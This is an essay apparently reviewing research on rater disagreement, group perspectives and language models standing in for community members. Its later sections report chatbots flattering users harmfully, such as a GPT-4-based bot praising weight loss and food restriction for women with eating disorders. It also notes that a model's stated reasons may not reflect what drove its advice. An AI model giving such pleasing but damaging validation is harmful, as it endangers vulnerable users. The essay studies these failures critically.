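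The real groups were no more useful for prediction than the random ones. On a measure of accuracy where 100 is perfect, predictions of women's ratings scored 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random groups. None of these differences was statistically significant.

This was a demanding test because the model had already learned from each person's own ratings. Once a model has been trained on a woman's ratings of a dozen comments, adding her gender may barely improve its predictions. The comments also covered many subjects, and Orlikowski and colleagues expect group membership to matter more when the comments are about the groups themselves, as they were in ModelCitizens.

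In the follow-up, *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested predictions for raters who were not in the training data. They trained Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings from five tasks, which included judging how offensive a comment was and how polite an email was. For raters in the training data, predictions were better when the model also received their age, gender, race and education, but much better still when it received only an identification number for each rater instead. For new raters, demographic details made almost no difference.

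The details helped mainly with raters who had an unusual combination of attributes. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as an ID number would. The model had learned how such individuals rate, and hardly anything about how women, Hispanic people or graduates rate as groups.

*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) offers a partial rebuttal. Its model learns from the full combination of a rater's attributes, and several attributes formed visible patterns in a map of the raters based on what it learned. This suggests that studying attributes one at a time can miss something. But a full combination can also identify one person, so some of what the model learned may again be about individuals.

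Other facts about raters may be more informative than demographics. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the variation. The paper instead examines what people disclose about their attitudes, relationships and past experiences. For the advice about after-work drinks, a rater's history of burnout might matter more than whether they are autistic.

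### How a real difference can predict so little

A group difference can be real and still be nearly useless for predicting what one person will say. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, explain this by dividing each verdict into three parts:

verdict = baseline + group shift + personal remainder

The baseline is how people in general judge the item. The group shift is how far people with a certain background tend to depart from it. The personal remainder is everything else about the rater, and it averages to zero over many people. If the remainder has variance σ² for one person, it has variance σ²/n in the average of n people. With a large enough panel, the remainder almost disappears, while the group shift stays the same size.

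Suppose 55% of members and 45% of outsiders would call a comment toxic, and a panel has equal numbers of each. Guessing each rater's verdict from their group would be right 55% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. Group membership explains just 1% of the variance in verdicts, because the variance between the two groups is 0.05² = 0.0025 and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Yet a team that asked 1,000 people from each group could be confident that the gap was real. The gap would also change the label, since most members would call the comment toxic and most outsiders wouldn't.

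Wang and colleagues found that group membership explains similarly small shares of the variation in real ratings. They examined three datasets, including DICES, a collection of safety ratings for conversations between people and chatbots. DICES averages 81 ratings per conversation, so chance affects its average ratings much less than those of a three-person panel. No single attribute, such as age or gender, explained more than 1.7% of the variation in DICES or more than 6.2% in any of the three datasets. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two raters from different groups.

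These small percentages can reflect sizeable gaps between groups. If two groups are the same size and their combined verdicts are evenly split, the share of variation explained is the square of the gap between the groups. A share of 1.7% would then correspond to a gap of about 13 percentage points, and 6.2% to a gap of about 25.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether giving language models a rater's background helps them predict verdicts. It made little difference for individual raters, and trained models did slightly worse with it. But it improved predictions of the average verdict across all raters. For models given instructions but no extra training, the mean squared error of these predictions fell from 0.191 to as low as 0.128. Group differences don't explain all of this gain, because the background details also improved the models' estimates of the baseline, which shouldn't depend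 on who the rater is. Describing a reader may prompt a model to reason more about how people would react.

One autistic rater is therefore a poor guide to what autistic people think of a reply, and replacing one outsider with one group member will often leave the verdict unchanged. Finding a group's typical verdict requires a panel large enough for personal differences to cancel out.

### Raters in different countries

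Most of these studies compared people within one country. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, examined whether culture matters after accounting for age, gender and ethnicity. They searched 1,062 records and found only eight datasets with both cultural and demographic information about raters. They used the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey, to sort the raters' countries into cultural zones such as Latin America and Orthodox Europe.

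In six of the eight datasets, a rater's cultural zone helped predict their safety ratings even when the model included their demographics. Adding the zones reduced the unexplained variation between raters by 4.6% on average. So culture has an effect beyond demographics, but people from the same zone still differ a great deal.

Saakyan and colleagues then estimated how often a missing culture would change a label. They grouped countries into four blocs by whether people's values were more traditional or secular, and more focused on survival or self-expression. An item counted as culturally sensitive if a majority in exactly one bloc would probably call it unsafe. One example was a comment calling the Roman Catholic Church disgusting. All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries objected to it, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did.

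In most of the datasets, about 10% of items were culturally sensitive in this sense. The rate was 13% in the larger part of DICES, where 119 people in India and the United States rated 990 conversations. In 107 of the 130 sensitive conversations, only the bloc with traditional, survival-oriented values (presumably the Indian raters) objected.

The 10% figure depends on a lenient threshold. A bloc needed only three raters, and an item could count as culturally sensitive if the method put the probability that only one bloc objected just above 50%. If two of three raters call an item unsafe, the method gives a probability of about 69% that most of their bloc would agree. Two people could therefore be enough to get an item classified as culturally sensitive, provided the other blocs clearly considered it safe. With a 70% threshold, the rate fell to about 3%.

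Language models are not yet a cheap substitute for raters from each bloc. Saakyan and colleagues tested four fairly small models, and none reliably predicted the blocs' verdicts. But after training, a small model could often tell culturally sensitive items from those every bloc considered safe. A developer could use such a model to choose which items to show to a more varied panel.

A developer with a varied panel would still have to choose which blocs' objections to act on. Saakyan and colleagues describe sensitive items as those a narrower panel would misclassify as safe, which assumes that the objecting bloc is right. Another of their examples is a comment that congratulated Uganda on "fighting back against violent homosexuality". Eleven of 15 raters from secular, self-expressive countries considered it harmful, compared with one of five from secular, survival-oriented countries. A moderation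 system that acted on every bloc's objections would remove both this comment and the one that criticised the Catholic Church.

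## When members disagree with one another

A large enough panel of members gives a reliable average for a group, but the average can hide a split. If 60% of a group object to an output and 40% welcome it, someone has to decide whether "the group" objects. Most developers can't afford a large panel for every question, so they rely on a substitute, such as a handful of members, a community leader, an outsider who knows the group or a language model. Choosing a substitute is easy when members mostly agree, but they hardly agree on some questions.

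### Slurs that members have reclaimed

Some groups have reclaimed slurs used against them, so the same word can be hateful from one speaker and affectionate from another. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied three such words: the f-word for LGBTQIA+ people, the n-word for Black people and the b-word for women. For each word, they selected 100 social media posts containing it and asked members of the communities that had reclaimed it to annotate them. Six people annotated the f-word posts, six the n-word posts and nine the b-word posts.

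Because the posts didn't reveal who had written them, annotators decided twice whether a moderation system should report each post as hate speech, once assuming the author belonged to the group and once assuming the author didn't. They also judged whether the word was derogatory and what kind of reclamation was present, if any. Reclamation could express pride in belonging to the group, or camaraderie between members who would not accept the word from anyone else. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha within each set of annotators.

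| Question | f-word | n-word | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Report the post if the author is a member? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report the post if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.25 |
| Which kind of reclamation, if any? | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Overall | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

These values are even lower than those for ModelCitizens. Chance and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is a real feature of these communities, not an error, and that members' labels alone can't be a reliable gold standard.

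Part of the disagreement probably has more ordinary causes. The annotators had no training, and some couldn't tell the two kinds of reclamation apart. They also lacked context. One post joked about women who "want a lemonade moment", which one annotator took as a reference to Beyoncé and another considered nonsense. Those two may have had the same values but different knowledge of music. The overall figures are close to simple averages over seven questions, one of which was optional and produced almost no agreement. The −0.06 for the n-word may have the same problem as Meg and Owen's marks, since nearly everyone would probably report an outsider who uses the word. Nobody annotated the posts a second time, so it is unclear how stable the answers were.

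Interviews with seven of the annotators provide better evidence of real differences. One trans person, whom the study counted as a member, did not reclaim the f-word because they thought it belonged to gay men who aren't trans. Another interviewee had grown up with slurs in a different language that carried overtones of class and caste, and the English word sounded "chic" by comparison. Both people interviewed about the b-word first knew it as an insult to women and came across its friendlier uses later, for example at college or on social media. One person interviewed about the n-word had grown up in Nigeria, where other slurs were more common. Discussion might clear up the lemonade joke, but it can't remove these differences in background.

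According to one interviewee, a moderator who removes a post protects the people it hurts but also silences those who use the word among themselves. "I don't know what a better world would be like," the interviewee said.

Members who disagree with one another can still expose a tool's faults when they disagree with it in the same direction. Chance and colleagues compared the annotators' answers with scores from Perspective API, a widely used moderation tool. For the n-word posts, the tool's scores differed by an average of 0.14 from the share of annotators who would report the post if an outsider had written it. The average difference was 0.42 when annotators judged the posts as if the author were Black. The tool's scores therefore fit the assumption that every author is an outsider. The tool also gave a high score to a post that used the British slang word for cigarettes and was about smoking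 20 at once.

### What affinity groups do to a sample

Chance and colleagues recruited their annotators through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, organisations for people who work in or study AI. Fifty-four people filled in the screening survey and 21 finished the annotation. The team chose these channels partly so that the annotators would have similar education levels and a similar understanding of content moderation.

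Annotators with similar education and jobs probably agree more than the whole community would, which would make the real divisions deeper than the study suggests. But AI organisations are international, and several annotators had learned about these words outside the United States or spoke English as a second language, so a panel of Americans might have agreed more.

Recruitment also affects which views are present. People who join an organisation for queer researchers have often thought and talked about being queer, which standpoint theorists would count in their favour. Queer people who avoid such organisations, or have never heard of them, had no chance to take part. Screening out anyone who felt uncomfortable with the task was considerate, but it may have excluded the people these words hurt most and made the panel more tolerant of the words than the community is.

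The study still supports the claim that the communities are divided, because a few members who disagree are enough to establish that, however unusual they are. But a developer can't use it to estimate whether 30% or 70% of queer people would want a given post removed. Chance and colleagues are clear about this and did not aim for a representative sample.

A better sample would require a list of members to draw from, and people are not always sure whether they belong on it. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, recruited 90 people in the Netherlands for a study of Straattaal, a variety of Dutch with many words from migrants' languages. They asked participants before and after the experiment whether they considered themselves users of it, and 21 gave inconsistent answers. Some may have claimed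 to be users because they thought only users could take part. Others may have changed their minds about what Straattaal is after seeing examples. A recruiter who asked only once would have put some people on the member panel who would have been on the outsider panel if asked at another time.

### Stories for five African communities

Members agree much more about some other subjects. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 19 "culture representatives" from five African communities to judge AI-generated stories about living with diabetes. Each story had four short paragraphs with pictures. The representatives spent a week practising on 20 stories and discussed their disagreements in an hour-long meeting. They then worked alone, scoring about 40 stories for their own community from 0 to 100 on how well each fitted its culture. Five language models scored the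 same stories.

The table gives the agreement between representatives as an intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the stories rather than the people scoring them. The last column gives the correlation between each model's scores and the representatives' average, from the worst model to the best.

| Community | Representatives | Agreement between them | Correlation with models |
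|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 3 | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.80 |
| Luo (Kenya) | 6 | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 4 | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.50 to 0.64 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 2 | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.26 to 0.40 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 4 | 0.33 | 0.39 to 0.51 |

The low figure for Xichangana is misleading, because the representatives agreed that the stories were bad and differed only over how bad. They gave the stories an average of only 24.5 points, and the scores hardly varied from story to story. The models' scores were 35 to 45 points higher. The stories were in fluent Portuguese, but one representative complained that the grammar was typical of Brazilians.

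After the scoring, each community held three focus groups of about two hours. Participants discussed stories they had agreed on, then stories that had divided them, and could keep or change their opinions. The discussions show why agreement was easier here than with slurs. A Hausa participant objected to a story that mentioned frying *tuwo shinkafa*, a rice dish that people boil. An AmaXhosa story presented *umxhentso*, a traditional dance, as food. Anyone who grew up in these communities would notice such errors, because members share knowledge of how to cook a dish much more widely than they share an attitude to a word.

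The panels were also small, and some were uniform in age and sex. All three Hausa representatives were women in their thirties, and both AmaXhosa representatives were women in their late twenties. Nobody in the study was over 44, although type 2 diabetes becomes more common with age. Three women of similar age may agree for reasons that have little to do with Hausa culture, and an older man might have found different faults. Ochieng and colleagues acknowledge that the 19 participants do not represent the full range of views in their communities.

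The focus groups partly make up for this, because people who know their community can describe disagreements within it even when nobody on the panel holds the other view. But they are then reporting what other members think, and they may get it wrong.

### The error in an estimate

If members have to guess what other members think, a well-informed outsider or a language model might guess just as well. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, treat this as a problem in statistics. The aim is to find out what share of a group would, for instance, call a comment toxic. One method is to ask some members for their own verdicts and take the average. The alternative is perspective-taking, in which a person or a model estimates the percentage. The same formula gives the expected error of both methods when a team averages k answers:

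expected squared error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Bias is how far the answers miss the true share on average. V is the variance of a single answer, and γ is the correlation between the errors of any two answers. Only the last term shrinks as the team collects more answers. The middle term, γV, comes from shared mistakes. If all the outsiders on a panel read the same news and have similar friends, the hundredth person's answer will mostly repeat the errors of the first ten.

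Suppose that 60% of autistic people would object to the advice about after-work drinks, and we estimate that share by asking one randomly chosen member, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The estimate is off by 0.4 with probability 0.6 and by 0.6 with probability 0.4, so the expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If members are chosen at random, their answers are unbiased and their errors are independent, so averaging four answers reduces the expected squared error to 0.24/4 = 0.06. A model whose estimates are off by 0.2 on average and have a variance of 0.02 has the same expected squared error, 0.2² + 0.02 = 0.06.

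| Source of the estimate | Bias² | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Four members | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Ten members | 0 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| One estimate from the model | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Ten estimates from the model, with independent errors | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.042 |

One answer from a fairly inaccurate model is therefore as good as the votes of four members, even though members know their own minds and the model has no experience of autism. A single member can only answer yes or no, which amounts to an estimate of 100% or 0%, and neither is close to 60%. The more evenly a group splits, the less one member's vote reveals about it. If 95% of members objected, one vote would have an expected squared error of only 0.0475, which is lower than the same model's.

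An error of 0.06 is still large, because it means a typical miss of about 24 percentage points. Errors of equal size can also have different consequences. If the model is biased downward, it will estimate the share of objectors at about 40% and usually get the majority wrong. Asking seven members gives a smaller expected error than asking the model any number of times, because repetition doesn't correct the model's bias.

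The members in this example are a random sample, but real panels seldom are. Suppose a team finds its four members through an autism advocacy group in which 80% would object. Their average then also has a bias of 0.2. Its expected squared error is 0.04 from the squared bias plus 0.16/4 from sampling variance, or 0.08, so the model would do slightly better than the members.

### How members, outsiders and models performed

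Amin and colleagues tested the idea on 120 online comments. An earlier study had collected direct verdicts on each comment from about 55 women and 54 men, and Amin's team added verdicts from about 15 non-binary people. They treated the share of each group that called a comment toxic as the correct answer. Separate participants and language models from several developers then estimated these shares without seeing the verdicts.

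For all three groups, a single estimate from the GPT models in the study was more accurate than a single person's, even when that person belonged to the group. Human estimates varied widely, and on average people underestimated how many members would find the comments toxic. For women's verdicts, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own votes, so the example with four members is realistic.

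Human outsiders did worse than members at estimating a group's view. The gap was especially large when women estimated men's reactions, and smaller when men estimated women's. Amin and colleagues explain this by dividing bias into two parts, picturing the wrong people and interpreting a comment by the wrong norms. For example, an older person guessing how young people react to the slang word "slay" may think mainly of a few relatives and then hear the word as violent. If each mistake shifts the estimate by 0.1 in the same direction, the total bias is 0.2 and its square is 0.04, twice the 0.02 expected if the mistakes were unrelated.

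They suggest that in people both mistakes come from the same source, their own social circle, while a model's mistakes come from different stages of its training and may partly cancel out. This is plausible, but the experiments don't measure the two mistakes separately. The finding that outsiders guess worse than members, and that some models guess better than both, doesn't depend on this explanation.

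The comments may also have been an easy test of knowledge about particular groups. Women and non-binary people gave almost the same verdicts on them, so a model could do well by knowing what people in general find toxic. Amin and colleagues therefore tested whether the estimates tracked the differences between groups from one comment to the next. For women and men, the correlation was 0.27 when people estimated their own group's view, 0.35 when they estimated the other group's and 0.34 for the best model. None of the models differed significantly from the members. Outsiders did at least as well as members on this measure, but all three correlations are modest.

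For men and non-binary people, the people estimating their own group's view reached 0.31, while several models reached only 0.05 to 0.08. Those models estimated how toxic a comment was well but could barely predict which group would mind it more. This is a serious limitation on using a model in place of members, because the reason to consult a particular group is that its view may differ from everyone else's.

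Letting a model reason at length before answering did not reliably help. One Qwen model was asked what share of non-binary people would consider "MEN ARE TRASH" toxic. It reasoned that non-binary people weren't the target and estimated 42%. The true figure was 89%, apparently because participants were reacting to the statement's hostility rather than its target.

### Small groups and combinations of groups

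Models tend to do worse on groups that are smaller or more narrowly defined. Amin and colleagues tested 16 models on DICES, the collection of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. All 16 made larger errors as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. Errors were also generally larger for Black raters than for white raters, probably because the training data contains less text about these groups, or mostly stereotypes of them.

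Some of the increase may come from the measurement. Fewer raters belong to a narrower group, so the "true" share is less certain, and even a perfect model would appear to make larger errors. But this can't be the whole explanation, because several models became more accurate when the group narrowed from Generation Z to Generation Z men, and then to those men with no more than a high school education. A narrow group that has written a lot online, or that others have described well, may be easier to predict than a broad one.

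Models are least reliable for the groups whose members are hardest to recruit. Amin and colleagues could obtain only 15 direct verdicts per comment from non-binary people, compared with more than 50 from women and from men. A team that uses a model because it can't find enough members will often have too few to check the model. A developer of advice for autistic people who speak a minority language may have to accept noisy verdicts from a panel of six.

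Narrowing the group can also reveal differences between subgroups that don't show up in the average. Suppose that 60% of LGBTQIA+ people would want a post with the f-word removed. If a quarter of them are trans, it could be that 90% of trans members and half of the others want it removed, or that 60% of both do. A model that estimated 60% for the whole group would be right in either case, but a moderator might reasonably treat the two cases differently.

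### When a model sounds like an outsider

Developers can also ask a model to answer as if it were a member. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested this practice with four models from 2023. The paper identified the two errors described at the start, misportrayal and flattening. It covered 16 identities and 3,200 human participants, all in the United States.

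For each question, the team collected up to three kinds of answers: from members, from outsiders imitating a member, and from models told to speak as one. It then measured whether the models' answers were closer to the members' or to the imitations. On the question of what it is like to have a certain identity in American society, the models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 16 of 24 comparisons when they spoke as a non-binary person, 18 of 24 as a person with impaired vision, and 23 of 24 as a white person. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 played a person with impaired vision and mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", though a blind person would more likely talk about immigration itself.

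Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Most online text doesn't record who wrote it, and white people, for example, rarely mention being white. When a text does mention an identity, the author often doesn't share it, as with much of the writing about blind people. The team found some support for this explanation when it replaced labels such as "Black man" with names common among Black men. The answers often moved closer to those of Black participants, though not all the way.

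The models also gave much more uniform answers than people did. Across 100 replies to the same question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of five possible positions. Replies in the voice of a non-binary person were often complaints that others ignored their pronouns. Real participants mentioned that too few people fit the popular image of being non-binary, or that they used more than one set of pronouns. Increasing the randomness of GPT-4's output turned the text into nonsense before the answers became as varied as people's.

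These results concern a different task from those of Amin and colleagues, which they seem to contradict. A model can accurately estimate that 60% of blind people would object to a picture even if it would explain their objections in an outsider's words. Wang and colleagues themselves found no sign of misportrayal when they asked whether a message was toxic, because identity made little difference to the answers.

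A model's uniform answers make it a poor imitation of a group but help it estimate the group's average, because they keep V small in the error formula. In the example about drinks, a model that answered "60%" every time would be an ideal source for the average. But if the same model played an autistic person 100 times and objected to the advice each time, its answers would leave out the 40% who had no objection. Developers therefore learn more by asking a model what share of a group would object than by asking it to pretend to be a member. They should still get the reasons from people, since an outsider's assumptions are most likely to appear in the reasons a model invents.

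The models that Wang and colleagues tested are more than three years old, and current ones may write more convincing imitations. The team expected the problem to persist as long as developers train models mainly to predict online text. The weak results for non-binary people in the newer study suggest that more recent models still have some of the same gaps.

### One leader for a whole community

A divided group can also settle its disagreements and then appoint someone to speak for it. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* takes this approach with three disability organisations. One represents people with impaired vision in Kenya, one represents people of short stature in Kenya, and one represents people with dwarfism in the United States. A Community Scorer is a model that learns to rate images as one designated leader of an organisation does.

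Each organisation began by choosing 400 real photographs that showed how its members wanted to appear. The Kenyan organisation for people with impaired vision, which represents more than 3,000 learners, held a workshop with 16 people and consulted more than 50 on visits to schools and other places. The process took three months. The researchers then turned the descriptions of 100 photographs into prompts for three image generators, which produced about 300 images per community. They asked each leader to rate the images from 1 to 5, and used the ratings to train the scorer and choose its best version. One community did not supply all 300 ratings, and its scorer was unreliable.

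To test the scorers, the researchers wrote 40 new prompts for each community, such as "A blind person cooking", and the same leaders rated the resulting images. The table shows how closely each method's ranking of the images matched the leaders' ranking, measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation.

| Method | Impaired vision, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, United States |
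|---|---|---|---|
| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Same model without the training | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| LLaVAScore, the best ready-made metric | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The trained scorers did significantly better than the untrained model in all three communities. Their lead over LLaVAScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When used as filters, the scorers let through 20% to 50% of the images that leaders considered bad, compared with at least 95% for the untrained model. They kept 69% to 90% of the good ones.

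All of these tests compare a scorer with the leader who trained it, so they show how well a model can learn one person's judgement. No other member rated the images. The 50 people in Kenya helped choose photographs and discuss priorities, but they never saw how the leader applied those priorities to individual images.

That step depends heavily on the leader's judgment. The Kenyan leader for people with impaired vision wanted images to show blind learners using their devices properly and studying alongside sighted classmates. An image that did this well could get a high rating even if the braille device looked slightly wrong, but another member who uses that device every day might reject it immediately. The descriptions of the chosen photographs often call people confident, proud or independent. An advocacy organisation has good reasons to prefer these pictures, for instance to counter the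 belief that educating blind children is pointless, but some of its members may be tired of having to look inspiring.

The leader's own judgement also changed over time. When the leader rated some of the images again six months later, agreement between the two rounds was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most ratings that changed did so by a single point, and the researchers think the leader had become better at spotting faults such as implausible guide dogs. If so, the scorer learned from ratings the leader made with less experience.

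The researchers defend using one rater by arguing that the leader earned the right to speak for the community through building a consensus, and that the ratings reflect priorities the leader had negotiated with its members. This argument is reasonable when the question is how an organisation wants to present its members in public, because organisations routinely let one person speak for them. It gives weaker support to the claim that a scorer measures what "the community" prefers. By Alcoff's standards, members would also need to be able to learn how their leader had rated the images, object, and choose someone else. Members could read and dispute a rubric written with the community, but a trained scorer gives them only a number.

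In the error formula, a leader who rates by personal taste is a sample of one, while a leader who tries to report what members want is a perspective-taker, whose bias should be considerably smaller after consulting 50 people. The researchers could test which description fits the three leaders with fairly little effort, by asking 20 other members of each community to rate 30 of the images. That would take 600 ratings per community, compared with the 400 or so that a leader gave. If the leader's ratings were closer to the members' average than a typical member's were, the leader would be a good stand-in. If the members were split, the team could train a second scorer on the dissenters' ratings and use both scorers to find the images that divide the community.

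## When members like what may not be good for them

Suppose a developer asked every autistic worker in a country about a chatbot's advice and 90% said they liked it. The developer would know the group's opinion exactly, without relying on a panel, a leader or a model, but it still wouldn't know whether the advice was good for them. Researchers have run into this problem with autistic people who wanted help at work and with women recovering from eating disorders. Philosophers have long argued about when anyone may say that people are wrong about what is good for them.

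### Eleven workers and a job coach

Jang and colleagues invited 11 autistic adults to ask two chatbots about communication problems they had faced at work. One ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. The other was actually a graduate student with three years' work experience who had asked a professional how best to support an autistic colleague. Participants believed both were software. They had two conversations of up to ten minutes with each and scored every conversation from 1 to 7.

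| Question | GPT-4 | Disguised human |
|---|---|---|
| How helpful were the replies? | 5.75 | 4.20 |
| How well did it understand you? | 6.05 | 4.75 |
| Would you use it in future? | 6.00 | 4.35 |
| How dependable is it? | 5.55 | 4.40 |

Nine of the 11 participants preferred GPT-4 overall. Nine praised its formatting, such as numbered lists, and seven its speed. Jang and colleagues point out that many of the qualities people liked had little to do with the substance of the advice. The student often asked questions before advising, which seven participants found off-putting, whereas GPT-4 guessed at the context and answered straight away. Good advisers often ask questions first, so the ratings may have penalised the student for doing so.

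A counsellor and job coach who runs a training programme for autistic students then spent 150 minutes reading the conversations. She considered the student's replies satisfactory and much of GPT-4's advice close to her own. She called its recommendation to keep written records of a dispute with a supervisor "great, actually, perfect". But she thought some of its advice could mislead people. GPT-4 told users to be approachable without explaining what that involves. In most offices it includes eye contact, which many autistic people find hard. GPT-4 also encouraged someone to embrace their unique qualities, though many autistic people have got into trouble at work for doing so. When users planned to ask a supervisor for adjustments, it tended to assume that the supervisor would agree.

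The coach predicted what would happen when people acted on the advice. Her predictions remain untested because the sessions ended before anyone could act on it, and nobody followed up with the participants. She was also the only coach, and another might have judged the advice differently, since psychiatrists who rated identical chatbot replies disagreed widely.

The two verdicts may not conflict. Five participants said they had nobody to rely on for this kind of help. One called her mother's reactions "50/50 dangerous", and another had stopped consulting her husband because his advice was hurtful. These participants were comparing GPT-4 with the help they had, while the coach was comparing it with good coaching, which few of them could get. GPT-4 could easily be better than the first and worse than the second.

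### Praise for eating less

The eating disorder case is more troubling, because the chatbot sometimes worked against what its users had said they wanted. In *Private Yet Social* (2024), Choi, Kim and colleagues gave 26 Korean-speaking women a chatbot called WellnessBot for ten days. It ran on a late-2023 version of GPT-4, now long superseded. All the women identified as having an eating disorder, and half had a formal diagnosis. Each wrote a plan listing her recovery goals, warning signs and ways of coping, and the chatbot used this plan in its replies. The researchers vetted the plans and asked one woman to remove the goal of losing weight.

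Of the 25 women who answered the question, 20 rated WellnessBot helpful or very helpful for their recovery and one rated it unhelpful. In interviews, nobody reported harm.

The researchers found many examples of this in the chat logs. One woman wrote that her weight had gone down since the day before, and WellnessBot called this "really amazing" and told her to keep going. Another thought she had overeaten at breakfast. WellnessBot recommended a jelly because it was low in calories and assured her that everything she had eaten except the cookie was nutritious. A woman with anorexia wrote that she had wanted more snacks but made herself stop, and WellnessBot replied, "You did a great job holding back".

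This last woman also gave one of the best accounts of the chatbot's benefits. She talked to her husband at its suggestion, he looked into hospitals for her, and she decided to eat more and feel less guilty about it. A single helpfulness rating would have to cover both conversations.

Choi and colleagues attribute participants' silence about harm mostly to trust. They had warned participants that the chatbot might give harmful advice, but many assumed that an AI trained on so much data must be reliable. The illness may also have played a part. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) write in *Safer for Whom?* that people can experience an eating disorder as part of who they are instead of as an illness. Someone who does could easily take praise for eating less as kindness.

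The researchers decided which replies were harmful by reading the logs and comparing them with earlier clinical research. They don't mention having a clinician rate the replies, and they don't count the harmful ones. Before the study, they had asked four researchers in digital health and language models to try WellnessBot while imagining that they had an eating disorder. The only major complaint was that it was slow. Either expertise in a neighbouring field wasn't enough to find the faults, or the faults appeared only in conversation with people who actually had an eating disorder.

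Nobody knows whether the women ended up better or worse off. On a questionnaire after the ten days, they reported more confidence in their treatment and less concern about their illness. Less concern could mean that a woman with anorexia is recovering or that she sees less reason to eat. The study had no comparison group, reported symptom scores only from before the women used the chatbot, and measured no long-term outcomes.

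The team's follow-up, *Collective Voice* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025), used the same version of GPT-4 and apparently the same 26 women, since their symptom scores match, so it is not an independent check. It does show how much people's preferences depend on a chatbot's manner. The team built a second chatbot that told stories of its own recovery from an eating disorder. The women knew the stories were simulated, but on the whole they felt a stronger bond with this chatbot than with WellnessBot and found it more emotionally supportive.

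Newer models still have the problem. For Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues' *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026), a clinician on the team reviewed 268 replies from three small models released in 2024. They marked as unsafe up to about 30% of replies to neutral requests, and 68.2% in risky contexts, such as when the user disclosed a disorder and asked for a very low-calorie meal plan. Wang and colleagues tested three models from 2026 on 97 questions from an online eating disorder forum and had Claude grade the replies by clinically informed criteria. High-risk replies were about twice as common without a short user profile as with one. Safety scores rose by 10 to 14 points when the profile mentioned a disorder. Apparently the models can be more careful but often miss the danger unless the user states it, and someone who doesn't think she is ill has no reason to mention a disorder.

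### Advice to play it safe

A chatbot can also harm people by talking them out of things, and autistic people disagree with one another about this. The advice about after-work drinks came from an audit of 12 dilemmas, each built around a stereotype of autistic people. For each wording of a dilemma, Wohn and colleagues either described the user as autistic, as having the stereotyped trait or as having its opposite, or gave no description. They ran each combination ten times, producing about 345,000 replies. The six models, all since superseded, were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V3.

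Mentioning autism significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 model-dilemma pairs, and the largest changes favoured avoidance. Models became more likely to tell users to skip a date, to let a stranger's rudeness pass or to suggest a film they had already seen ten times. On choices like the film, DeepSeek V3 was nearly four times as likely to recommend the familiar option when autism was mentioned.

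The 11 autistic interviewees were split over whether this caution was affirming or infantilising. One was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out, and said such advice "could have really negative effects on the person". Another thought the caution "kind of makes sense" in this scenario. Some approved of the caution in one situation and found it patronising in another.

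Their opinions also depended on presentation. Many interviewees who had seen only a chart of the changed recommendations assumed that the model was biased or condescending, but they often softened after reading its explanation. One had expected condescending reasoning and was surprised that the explanation mentioned the user's comfort. The recommendation was the same, and the reason a model gives may not be what produced its recommendation. A developer could therefore raise members' ratings by adding a considerate sentence without improving the advice.

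The interviewees judged a few examples that the researchers had picked. The users in them were imaginary, and nobody acted on the advice. The study documents a disagreement about how cautious a chatbot should be, but it can't show which side is right.

### What a member's good consists of

Whether any of these people misjudged what was good for them depends on what makes something good for a person. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) divided the answers into three kinds, and philosophers still use this division.

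Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not suffering. This seems to favour members as judges, because nobody else feels what they feel, but their ratings capture how a reply feels on first reading. Hedonism also counts every later feeling, and members have no special ability to predict those. For example, praise for skipping a snack might please someone for a minute and contribute to months of misery.

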